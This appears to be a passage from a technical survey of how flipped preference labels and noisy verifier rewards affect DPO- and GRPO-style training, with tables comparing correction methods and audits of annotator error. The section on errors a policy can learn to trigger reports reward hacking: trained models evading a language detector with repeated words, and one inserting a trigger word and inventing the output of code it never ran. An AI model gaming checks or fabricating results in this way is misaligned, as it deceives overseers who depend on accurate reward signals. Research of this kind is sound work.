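Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers added no flips. Errors already in UltraFeedback could explain some of this, but DPO's settings probably matter more. A second epoch raised DPO's score on clean labels from 37.8 to 50.0, so DPO was still improving quickly after one pass. All methods used the same learning rate and a β of 0.01, so a change to the loss that moves the policy further in the same number of steps could raise the win rate without correcting any label. Down-weighting contradicted labels moves the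 policy further because it removes updates that pull the other way, and Luo and colleagues note that it enlarges the reward gaps.

Clean-label DPO is thus a beatable opponent, not a ceiling. A more informative opponent would be DPO on clean labels with its β and training time tuned, or DPO at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. To isolate the harm from flips, one can instead compare each method with its own clean-trained policy. The opponent in every cell is still DPO after two epochs on clean labels:

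| Method | One epoch, no flips | One epoch, 30% | Two epochs, no flips | Two epochs, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.8 | 26.4 | 50.0 | 34.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 48.5 | 32.6 | 53.8 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 48.8 | 31.6 | 52.8 | 55.1 |

After one epoch, flips cost the two corrected methods 16 to 17 points, compared with 11 for DPO. The corrected policies were still better than DPO's, but they were not less sensitive to noise. Only after the second epoch did the loss disappear. Luo and colleagues explain this by the policy's sharper judgments in the second epoch, which made RW-DPO's suspicions more accurate. (Its one-epoch runs also used a lower threshold for suspicion.)

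Accuracy on clean test pairs suggests the opposite, even after two epochs. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO's policy ranked 61.2% of these pairs correctly, down from 65.1% without flips. DPO's accuracy fell only from 66.7% to 65.3%. cDPO had the highest accuracy at this flip rate but the lowest win rate. The test labels contain errors and the judge is biased, so neither measure shows conclusively whether the flips harmed RW-DPO's policy.

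### Learning the weights by rehearsal

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, start from a simple observation about weighted losses. If training gives more weight to labels that favour one response, the fitted odds for that response rise in proportion. The right ratio of weights therefore cancels the effect of the flips:

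weight ratio = clean odds / recorded odds.

In the example where the true win rate is 0.88 and the recorded rate is 0.73, labels favoring the better response need about 2.75 times the weight of labels favoring the worse one.

The clean odds are unknown, so the method, PACMR-DPO, trains a small network to choose the weights from the policy's implicit rewards. At each step it makes a trial update of the policy with the current weights, checks the result, and adjusts the network before making the real update. Qu and colleagues prove that an idealised version recovers the clean optimum if the check uses clean labels. PACMR-DPO replaces those labels with a consistency check. It translates prompts into Chinese and back, and rewards weights that lead the policy to prefer the same response for both versions. The proof doesn't cover the consistency check, since a policy can consistently prefer the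 wrong response.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on Anthropic's dialogues (HH). GPT-5.1 compared 800 responses per method with those of ordinary DPO. With ties counted as half, the win rates in percent were:

| Method | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 39 | 38 | 43 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
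| Robust DPO | 66 | 71 | 71 | 63 | 66 | 61 |
| Dr.DPO | 72 | 76 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 62 |
| PACMR-DPO | 74 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 80 | 62 |

The learned weights separated flipped from unflipped pairs well on TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, averaging 0.33 for flipped pairs and 0.72 for unflipped ones. On HH with 40% flipped, the averages were nearly equal (0.50 and 0.52), yet the policy still won 62% of comparisons with DPO. RW-DPO also improved results even where it barely distinguished flipped labels from unflipped ones.

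A much simpler rule came within two points of PACMR-DPO in four of the six settings and trailed it by about six points in the other two. The rule weights each DPO update by p, the probability that the policy gives to the label, so the strength of the update is p(1 − p), the same as for the symmetric loss. Giving the network clean labels for its check did not consistently improve the results.

### When a reward model absorbs the noise

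In the two-stage pipeline, false labels first distort the reward model, and optimisation then magnifies the distortion. Some responses score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. The harder developers select for high scores, the more of both kinds they select.

Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, its score is on average 2.50 above the mean, but its true reward is only 1.25 above the mean. With 1,000 responses, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The overestimate grows from 1.25 to 2.29, but the true reward still rises. It would fall only if errors were larger or more common among extreme responses, as with the checker that accepted any answer containing a certain phrase.

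*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured reward with a gold reward model in place of people. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, gold reward first grew with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined. A 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in DPO-style methods. These studies did not determine how the peak depends on the number of labels.

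Aouad and colleagues derive a limit that answers this. Let K be the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of true rewards, and p the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The average gain in true reward over the reference policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms come from separate arguments. A policy within a distance K of one chosen without knowledge of the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

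More data therefore helps slowly. With p = 0.01 and no limit on K, the bound is 3.26σ for 10,000 comparisons and 4.45σ for a million. It also suggests letting K grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels, since a larger K risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

The same upper bound holds when judges choose by the Bradley–Terry model instead of always picking the better response. Noise changes only the constant in the matching lower bound, which shows what a suitable set of comparisons can achieve. The argument for the upper bound also covers random flips, because it requires only that labels depend on the compared responses and on independent chance. If the only effect of flips at ε = 0.3 were to reduce a million labels to the equivalent of 160,000, the bound would fall by about 10%. This estimate is rough and doesn't cover errors that favour a particular kind of response.

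In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The best gold reward reached by selecting among up to 8,192 responses grew roughly with √(log M). This held when Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was looser (for the smallest reward model, R² fell from 0.99 to 0.95). A good fit shows only that the noise preserved the shape of the curve, and the noise may still have lowered the reward substantially. The measurement also assumes that the developer stops at the peak, which someone without a gold model could easily miss.

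In Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review test, label noise did more harm through a reward model than through DPO. The test covered one task at one flip rate, so it remains uncertain whether this holds in general.

### Which corrections beat DPO

The next table compares each correction with DPO trained on similarly flipped labels. It includes the studies above and Chowdhury and colleagues' test at a flip rate of 40%.

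| Correction | Random flip rates | Result compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | 10–40% | Better in all three studies, but about level after one epoch in the tests by Luo and colleagues |
| cDPO | 10–40% | Worse in all three studies |
| PLC-DPO | 10–30% | Better in the tests by Cho and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues |
| RW-DPO | 10–30% | Better in its one study |
| PACMR-DPO | 20–40% | Better in its one study |
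| Dr.DPO | 20–40% | Much better on Llama-2-7B, slightly better on a Qwen model |
| ROPO | 20–30% | Better with flips, but much worse on some unaltered data |

Robust DPO has the longest track record, and PLC-DPO is the only newer method here that a competing team has tested. Most of these experiments included no extra tuning for DPO, so part of each method's advantage over it may come from a better effective β rather than resistance to flipped labels.

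Nearly all of this evidence concerns random flips. When Luo and colleagues simulated feature-dependent flips, RW-DPO reduced DPO's average error in direction only from 34 to 32 degrees, and at a 40% flip rate every method was off by nearly 60 degrees. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports that its method withstood flips concentrated on close cases. But its labels record which of two preferences is stronger, so the result may not carry over to ordinary comparisons.

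When the chance of a flipped label depends on the pair being compared, FA-DPO still shows the clearest improvement over DPO for language models, apart from filtering with the true reward. However, the test suited FA-DPO's model of how labels are flipped.

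## Experiments: flipped rewards on tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming tasks offer the most direct test of whether noise lowers the performance at which training levels off. A program can compare an answer with the answer key or run code on tests, so researchers know which responses are correct without the fallible judge needed in the language-model experiments with comparisons. They can flip the rewards from this check at chosen rates during training, then measure accuracy on new problems with the unflipped check.

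The rewards in these experiments apply to single responses rather than comparisons, so only the general pattern carries over to preference labels, and the size of the losses may differ. In both settings, random flips weaken the average push towards better responses but don't reverse it, as long as the signal factor J is positive. A policy can also exploit weaknesses in a reward model fitted to comparisons, just as it can exploit those in a faulty checker.

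### Random flips with a KL penalty

El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small models with Dr.GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each run made ten passes through 7,473 problems, with five responses per problem and a KL weight β of 0.01. The table gives final accuracy in percent on 1,319 test problems. The corrected runs used the true flip rates:

| ρ+, ρ− | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
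|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

More noise meant lower accuracy in every uncorrected run, probably because noise made learning slower or less steady. The paper proves that noise also lowers the fixed point, but β is so low here that the theory predicts almost no difference between the endpoints. Even at J = 0.1, Dr.GRPO should eventually raise the success rate on a training problem from 20% to 99.98%.

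With Llama-3.2-1B, the corrected runs unexpectedly beat the clean run by 3 to 5 points at the three lowest noise levels. The correction can at best restore the clean update on average, and it adds random variation, so there is no theoretical reason for it to do better than clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. The clean run may also have scored low by chance, which can't be ruled out because every run used the same random seed and the tables give no spread between runs.

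They also trained three larger models on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Clean | J = 0.7, uncorrected | J = 0.7, corrected | J = 0.3, uncorrected | J = 0.3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9 | 39.7 | 43.3 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

At J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2, although their clean runs ended at almost the same accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B even did better at J = 0.3 than at J = 0.7. The theory uses only the error rates, β and the reference policy's success rate, and it doesn't obviously explain this difference. Llama-3.2-3B may have learned little from the rewards even when they were clean, so it had little accuracy to lose. The tables don't give accuracy before training, which is needed to check both this explanation and the paper's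 theorem that a policy trained on noisy rewards still beats the reference policy.

### The baseline that nobody ran

The correction raised accuracy in all 22 Dr.GRPO comparisons in the main experiments, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But with one pair of flip rates for the whole dataset, the correction has the same effect as lowering the KL weight β and raising the learning rate. El Mansouri and colleagues kept β at 0.01 and the learning rate at one millionth in every run, and never compared the correction with an uncorrected run that had these two settings tuned for the noise. The experiments therefore show that stronger reward updates helped under these settings, but not that developers need a noise correction to produce those updates.

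A separate test suggests that the original settings were far from ideal. The main runs did not use clipping, the usual limit on the size of an update. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for 50 steps with and without it. These are the accuracies with the usual clipping range from PPO:

| J | Neither | Correction only | Clipping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51.3 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
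| 0.5 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 53.8 | 58.8 |
| 0.3 | 41.8 | 47.4 | 48.5 | 56.2 |

Clipping alone helped about as much as the correction alone, and the two together helped more than either. At J = 0.3, 50 steps with both reached 56.2% accuracy, compared with 54.7% after ten full passes with only the correction. With a much tighter clipping range, the correction lost most of its benefit, and at J = 0.3 it slightly lowered accuracy. The test included no runs with clean rewards, so it does not show how much noise lowers accuracy when training uses clipping.

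### Reward models as checkers

In a more realistic test, El Mansouri and colleagues replaced the random flips with the errors of existing reward models. They counted positive scores as 1 and negative scores as 0, and estimated the error rates from correct answers and edited, incorrect ones. The results for Dr.GRPO on GSM8K were:

| Reward model | Estimated ρ+, ρ− | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected → corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected → corrected |
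|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22, 0.32 | 0.46 | 72.6 → 74.9 | 64.0 → 68.5 |
| AceMath-7B | 0.02, 0.39 | 0.59 | 70.9 → 73.2 | 52.5 → 59.2 |

AceMath-7B had a higher J than Llama3.1-8B-ORM, but both policies did worse with it. With Llama3.1-8B-ORM, they did much better than with random flips at a similar J. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, reached 72.6%, compared with 65.9% under random flips at J = 0.5. An error rate measured on edited answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well a reward model will train a policy.

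With Llama3.1-8B-ORM and the correction, both policies also slightly outperformed their runs on perfect rewards. Training on clean rewards therefore did not set an upper limit on performance, just as training DPO on clean labels did not in the experiments with comparisons.

On APPS, a set of programming problems, the reward model accepted 53% of incorrect programs. The correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5%. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's from 8.55% to 8.68%, a gain of only about five problems out of 3,765.

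When GRPO is used instead of Dr.GRPO, the correction must also adjust the standard deviation. This version raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K by 2 to 3 points, both with random flips and with the two reward models. Here too, a lower β and a higher learning rate might have produced the same gain.

### Random flips without a penalty

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction that the sign of J decides whether a policy improves. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, setting β to zero and sampling eight programs per problem. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt. After training, the averages were:

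| J | ρ+, ρ− | Solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0, 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2, 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0, 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7, 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The policy improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. The speed of the collapse is harder to explain, because at a success rate of 12.8%, the theory predicts that a policy with J = −0.1 initially gets worse at only about 7% of the speed at which clean rewards improve it. Rad and colleagues suggest that worse policies may write longer programs that exceed the length limit. These earn no reward even if they would have been correct, which lowers J further. Training may also destroy an ability more easily than it builds one, since a single repeated mistake can make every program fail.

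At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The size of the advantages early in training explains this better than the account Rad and colleagues give. At a success rate of 12.8%, the average advantage gap between correct and incorrect programs is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Rad and colleagues instead point to their result on late training, where the remaining error shrinks faster if there are no false negatives. But that result implies that the checker with only false positives should do better, and it did worse.

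The same calculation gives a gap of 1.54 for the checker with J = 0.7, about the same as for the checker with only false negatives, but the policy trained with the J = 0.7 checker gained almost twice as much. This is probably because each problem has only eight programs. At the average success rate, a checker that rejects 70% of correct programs gives all eight a reward of 0 about 73% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. With the J = 0.7 checker, this happens only about 6% of the time.

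All the noisy runs with positive J ended below the clean run, but training stopped after two passes through the data. Rad and colleagues take no position on where longer training would have ended. Either slower learning or a lower plateau could explain these results. Researchers could distinguish the two by training clean and noisy policies until both stop improving, at several values of β, but neither paper does this.

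In *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) also found lower accuracy when they trained on noisy rewards without a correction. Gupta and Joshi found that accuracy fell outside mathematics too, with Llama-3.2-3B dropping from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-C, a test of science questions.

### Flipping every reward for a question

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported much smaller losses in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. When they flipped a question's reward, they flipped it for all four responses. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, where J is zero, training failed.

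In another experiment, they rewarded responses only for containing phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking the answer, and accuracy still rose from 5% to a peak of 70.2%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that noise is harmless, because most of the gain did not require correct rewards. Checking the answers raised the peak by only 5.6 points, and flipping 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points.

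The policy rewarded for using certain phrases got worse later in training because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. Comparing policies only by their peak scores misses such declines.

The tolerance also depends on the model. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B handled noise poorly, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped. At that rate J is still 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning.

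*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compares flipping all the rewards in a group with flipping individual rewards, using programs checked by unit tests. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the best validation score stayed within 2 points of the clean run when up to 15% of groups were flipped, but fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points when just 10% of individual rewards were flipped.

GRPO scores each response relative to its group, which may explain this. If all eight responses in a group are correct, flipping every reward still leaves the rewards equal, so the group produces no update. Flipping only one reward gives that response an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, so training discourages a correct answer. All-correct groups become more common as the policy improves.

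### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random flips with errors that depend on the response. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task on which clean rewards raised the success rate from about 20% to about 90%. They then built specific faults into the checker and tracked true success over 500 training steps.

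Random errors mostly delayed learning. False negatives that depended on the format also mostly delayed it, because the policy learned to avoid the rejected format. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then learned the arithmetic.

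False positives did lasting harm. One checker accepted answers close enough to the true value. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all responses earned the same reward and learning stalled. Other checkers accepted any response containing a certain word, and the result depended on which word it was. Gupta and Joshi report that one model's final success rate was 85.6% with clean rewards, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

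The model trained with "Certainly" put the word before mostly correct reasoning. The one trained with "python" wrote code that it couldn't run and then made up the output. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger as the average advantage, under true rewards, of the responses that contain it. If 20% of all responses are correct but only 10% of those with the trigger are, its conditional advantage is (0.1 − 0.2)/0.4, or −0.25, where 0.4 is the standard deviation of the rewards.

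The experiment was repeated with many three-token sequences as triggers. Training tended to collapse when the trigger was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage, and to plateau when a common trigger had a positive conditional advantage. Rare triggers with a positive conditional advantage could also spread, because training reinforced them along with correct answers. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared.

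An average error rate, and therefore J, cannot capture these differences. In one test, Egashira and colleagues stopped the checker from accepting wrong answers on one side of the true value. The initial false positive rate fell, but the policy ended up worse, probably because the remaining errors all pushed its answers in the same direction.

When a perfect checker was used for one step in ten, policies that would have plateaued improved after a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

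### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tests answer keys made of supposedly wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had produced. The paper reports that at least 16.4% of these answers were correct, because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker missed an equivalent form. An earlier study had trained on the same dataset, with these correct answers included, and found that accuracy fell only slightly.

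With those removed, the answer keys for the remaining 12,769 problems were all wrong. The policy trained on them with GRPO scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of harder competition problems. In another series of runs, the average drop in score grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

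These errors are what Yang and colleagues call active, because the policy already tends to produce the wrong answers in the key. The policy earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the clean ones, so its mistakes were easier to learn than the right answers. Its first-attempt accuracy still rose above its starting level, to about that of a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, which suggests that the gain came from formatting. With several attempts at each problem, the policy trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

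The researchers then tried five alternatives to plain GRPO on data in which half the keys were wrong. One was the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, which failed even though it was given the true error rates. None of the five consistently beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean keys.

Ordinary human mistakes did similar harm. The researchers found and corrected errors in 62% of 600 entries sampled from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original data lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points compared with training on the corrected data. The forward correction did not consistently help either.

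Training on answer keys filled with random whole numbers lowered accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points from its starting level, a larger drop than with keys filled with the model's own mistakes. This is surprising because a policy that never matches the key should learn nothing from it. Chance matches may be the cause. If one response in a group of 16 happens to match, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, so a few chance matches could strongly reinforce bad answers.

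### Gains from random rewards

If rewards are unrelated to the responses, J is zero and the theory predicts no systematic improvement. But in a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition.

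Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations:

- Clipping may favour habits that the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. With a clipping range of 20%, for example, an update can raise a probability of 0.1 only to 0.12 before the limit applies, but it can raise 0.9 all the way to 1. Random pushes could then favour what is already common.
- The model may have seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
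- The effect may depend on how strong the model is. One study calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

The first explanation is the most direct challenge to the theory. Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no effect to leading order when updates are small, but real updates may be too large for this result to apply. The second explanation is mostly consistent with the theory, because a policy could score better by recalling answers it already knew. The dispute remains open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

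Random rewards do not help Qwen models in general. Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points on Python problems with random rewards (J = 0), even though Rad and colleagues used clipping. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on half the questions, and Qwen-2.5-7B failed to learn on MATH-500, although they used PPO and a model without the extra mathematical training. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also train with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, so that they do not mistake gains from these sources for resistance to noise.

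## Observation: errors in real preference data and deployed training

Researchers who flip labels themselves know which ones are wrong. In a real dataset, the label is usually the only record of what the annotator preferred, so researchers can only estimate the flip rate indirectly, by comparing the label with a second person's choice, the same person's choice on another day, or an AI model's output.

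### What agreement between annotators measures

Labellers on one instruction-tuning project agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The project had screened them partly for agreement with the researchers. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and each labeller independently misses it with probability ε. Two labellers then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

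(1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.726, which gives ε ≈ 0.16.

But labels without errors could produce the same figure. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and the better response in each pair wins 84% of the time, two uncorrupted labels also agree about 73% of the time. Judges can also agree on a wrong answer. On trap questions like the February one, where 80% of labels are wrong, two judges agree 68% of the time, and when they agree, they are nearly always wrong.

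Papers on noisy labels often don't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. Rajaram and colleagues, for example, cite a 25% disagreement rate among labellers to support a "realistic" error range of 5% to 38%. The error rate would be about 15% if independent mistakes caused all of that disagreement, but zero if differences in taste caused all of it.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagree, using the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). Agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a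 slight preference.

The researchers then read samples of these contested pairs and recorded the causes. A pair could have several, and the table leaves out those involving refusals:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
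| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row is the closest to labelling error. It covers made-up facts and other faults in the responses, which one annotator may notice and another miss. Multiplying the row's percentages by the share of contested pairs gives only 5% to 6% of all pairs in either dataset. The estimate is rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of about 0.6). It also leaves out pairs where every annotator missed the same mistake.

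Most of the disagreement is therefore not corruption, but training can still handle it badly. A reward model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores rated its preferred response 1.57 points higher on pairs where annotators agreed and 1.22 points higher where they disagreed. Treating the minority's labels as errors and reversing them would widen the 1.22-point gap. If 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones, reversing the 40%'s labels would make the preference for short answers look unanimous.

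### The same annotator on another day

If a person rates the same thing differently on two occasions, those ratings can't reflect a stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot response ratings, where the same person had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 cases to the lack of any real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to confusion or careless reading, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. These attributions are interpretations, and the sample includes only inconsistent ratings, so the counts don't give an error rate.

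In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is. One rater gave a score of 100 to one wording of a request for dangerous reactor instructions and 0 to another wording of the same request. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more consistent half of raters scored requests 13.2 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. They also simulated panels of five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

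The 18.6% is probably too high even for this dataset. The paper's appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of raters was used, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half was used. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%. Only the sum of the two counts, 28 of 150 or 18.7%, comes close to the published figure, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The choice of prompts also makes majority verdicts in *PluriHarms* easy to change. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) wanted to study disagreement, so they aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where small shifts in ratings can reverse the majority.

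Part of the link between consistency and severity may come from how inconsistency is measured. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, the measure divides the variance of the ratings by the variance expected for random prompts. But prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who separates mild privacy requests from dangerous ones can count as inconsistent, while one who scores them all near 90 counts as consistent.

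The result is still a reason to doubt that rater noise averages out, because the two halves differed in a particular direction. It doesn't show which half was right, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a policy on either. It also doesn't provide an easy way to screen raters in advance, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

### Audits of preference datasets

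Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, tried to count wrong labels directly by auditing HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro each selected comparison next to a similar one whose label seemed to conflict, and asked whether either label was objectively wrong. In one confirmed error, a user who had been drinking asked about driving, and the annotator preferred a response that suggested a test drive to one that suggested taking the bus.

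Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a trained reward model instead and counted the labels it contradicted. With the UltraFeedback check by Cho and colleagues included for comparison, the estimates look similar:

| Audit | Dataset | Stand-in for the truth | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | HH-RLHF, random training pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% to 20% |
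| Song and colleagues | HH-RLHF, random test pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% |
| *RLTHF* | HH-RLHF | Reward model | 25% |
| *RLTHF* | TL;DR summaries | Reward model | 20% |
| Cho and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Reward model | 23% |

The similarity is weak evidence that any of them is right, because a reward model contradicts some labels even when none have been flipped. If the better response wins 75% of the time and each pair has one label, a perfect reward model disagrees with a quarter of the labels. *RLTHF* reports that DPO did better after the contradicted labels were reversed, but replacing chance choices with more probable ones could help even if no labels had been flipped.

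The AI verdicts depend heavily on which model is used. Song and colleagues also checked the suspicious pairs in the test set with two more models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, and all three gave the same verdict on only 48% of them. Gemini by itself confirmed 191 wrong labels. At least two models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38, which is 80% fewer than Gemini's count.

*Wait, that's not an option* (2024) reports a much higher figure. Three annotators checked 50 filtered HH-RLHF examples by hand and found that more than 40% of the preferred answers were inaccurate. This isn't the rate of flipped labels, because a label is still correct if the rejected answer was just as bad or worse.

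When Song and colleagues cleaned HH-RLHF by reversing 2,890 labels and deleting 974 pairs, the share of test pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly rose only from 68.5% to 69.0%. Label errors could still be harmful, because the cleaning affected just 2.4% of the data. If 15% of the labels are wrong, about five-sixths of the errors remained.

### Whether errors follow length, style or difficulty

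An average error rate of 15% could mean 15% on every pair, or 5% on four-fifths of the pairs and 55% on the rest, where most labels would rank the worse response higher.

Song and colleagues found wrong labels in 32% of the pairs their method flagged and 15% of random pairs. The method looks for labels that conflict with those of similar pairs, so it would also tend to flag labels flipped at random. The higher error rate among flagged pairs therefore doesn't show that errors depend on content.

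After one pass through the data, their DPO-trained model agreed with 71% of labels in a control sample. If wrong labels were random flips of pairs like those in the control sample, it should have agreed with about 29% of them. It agreed with 45% of the 245 wrong labels found by checking random pairs. Perhaps these errors fell on pairs whose responses were close in quality, or followed patterns common enough for the model to learn. Gemini may also have flagged some correct labels as wrong.

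Labeling errors could plausibly follow length and format, since these caused much of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues studied. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, cautions that some visitors may skim both answers and vote by length, tone or formatting. It adds that many such effects are ordinary human tendencies rather than annotation errors.

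Whether labels that favor long answers count as corrupted depends on what the developer wants the labels to record. Xu and colleagues, who developed FA-DPO, treat people's own judgment as the true preference and attribute flipped labels to outside causes such as distraction or tampering. By that definition, a correction should preserve a sincere preference for long answers and remove only the effect of skimming, but both produce the same labels.

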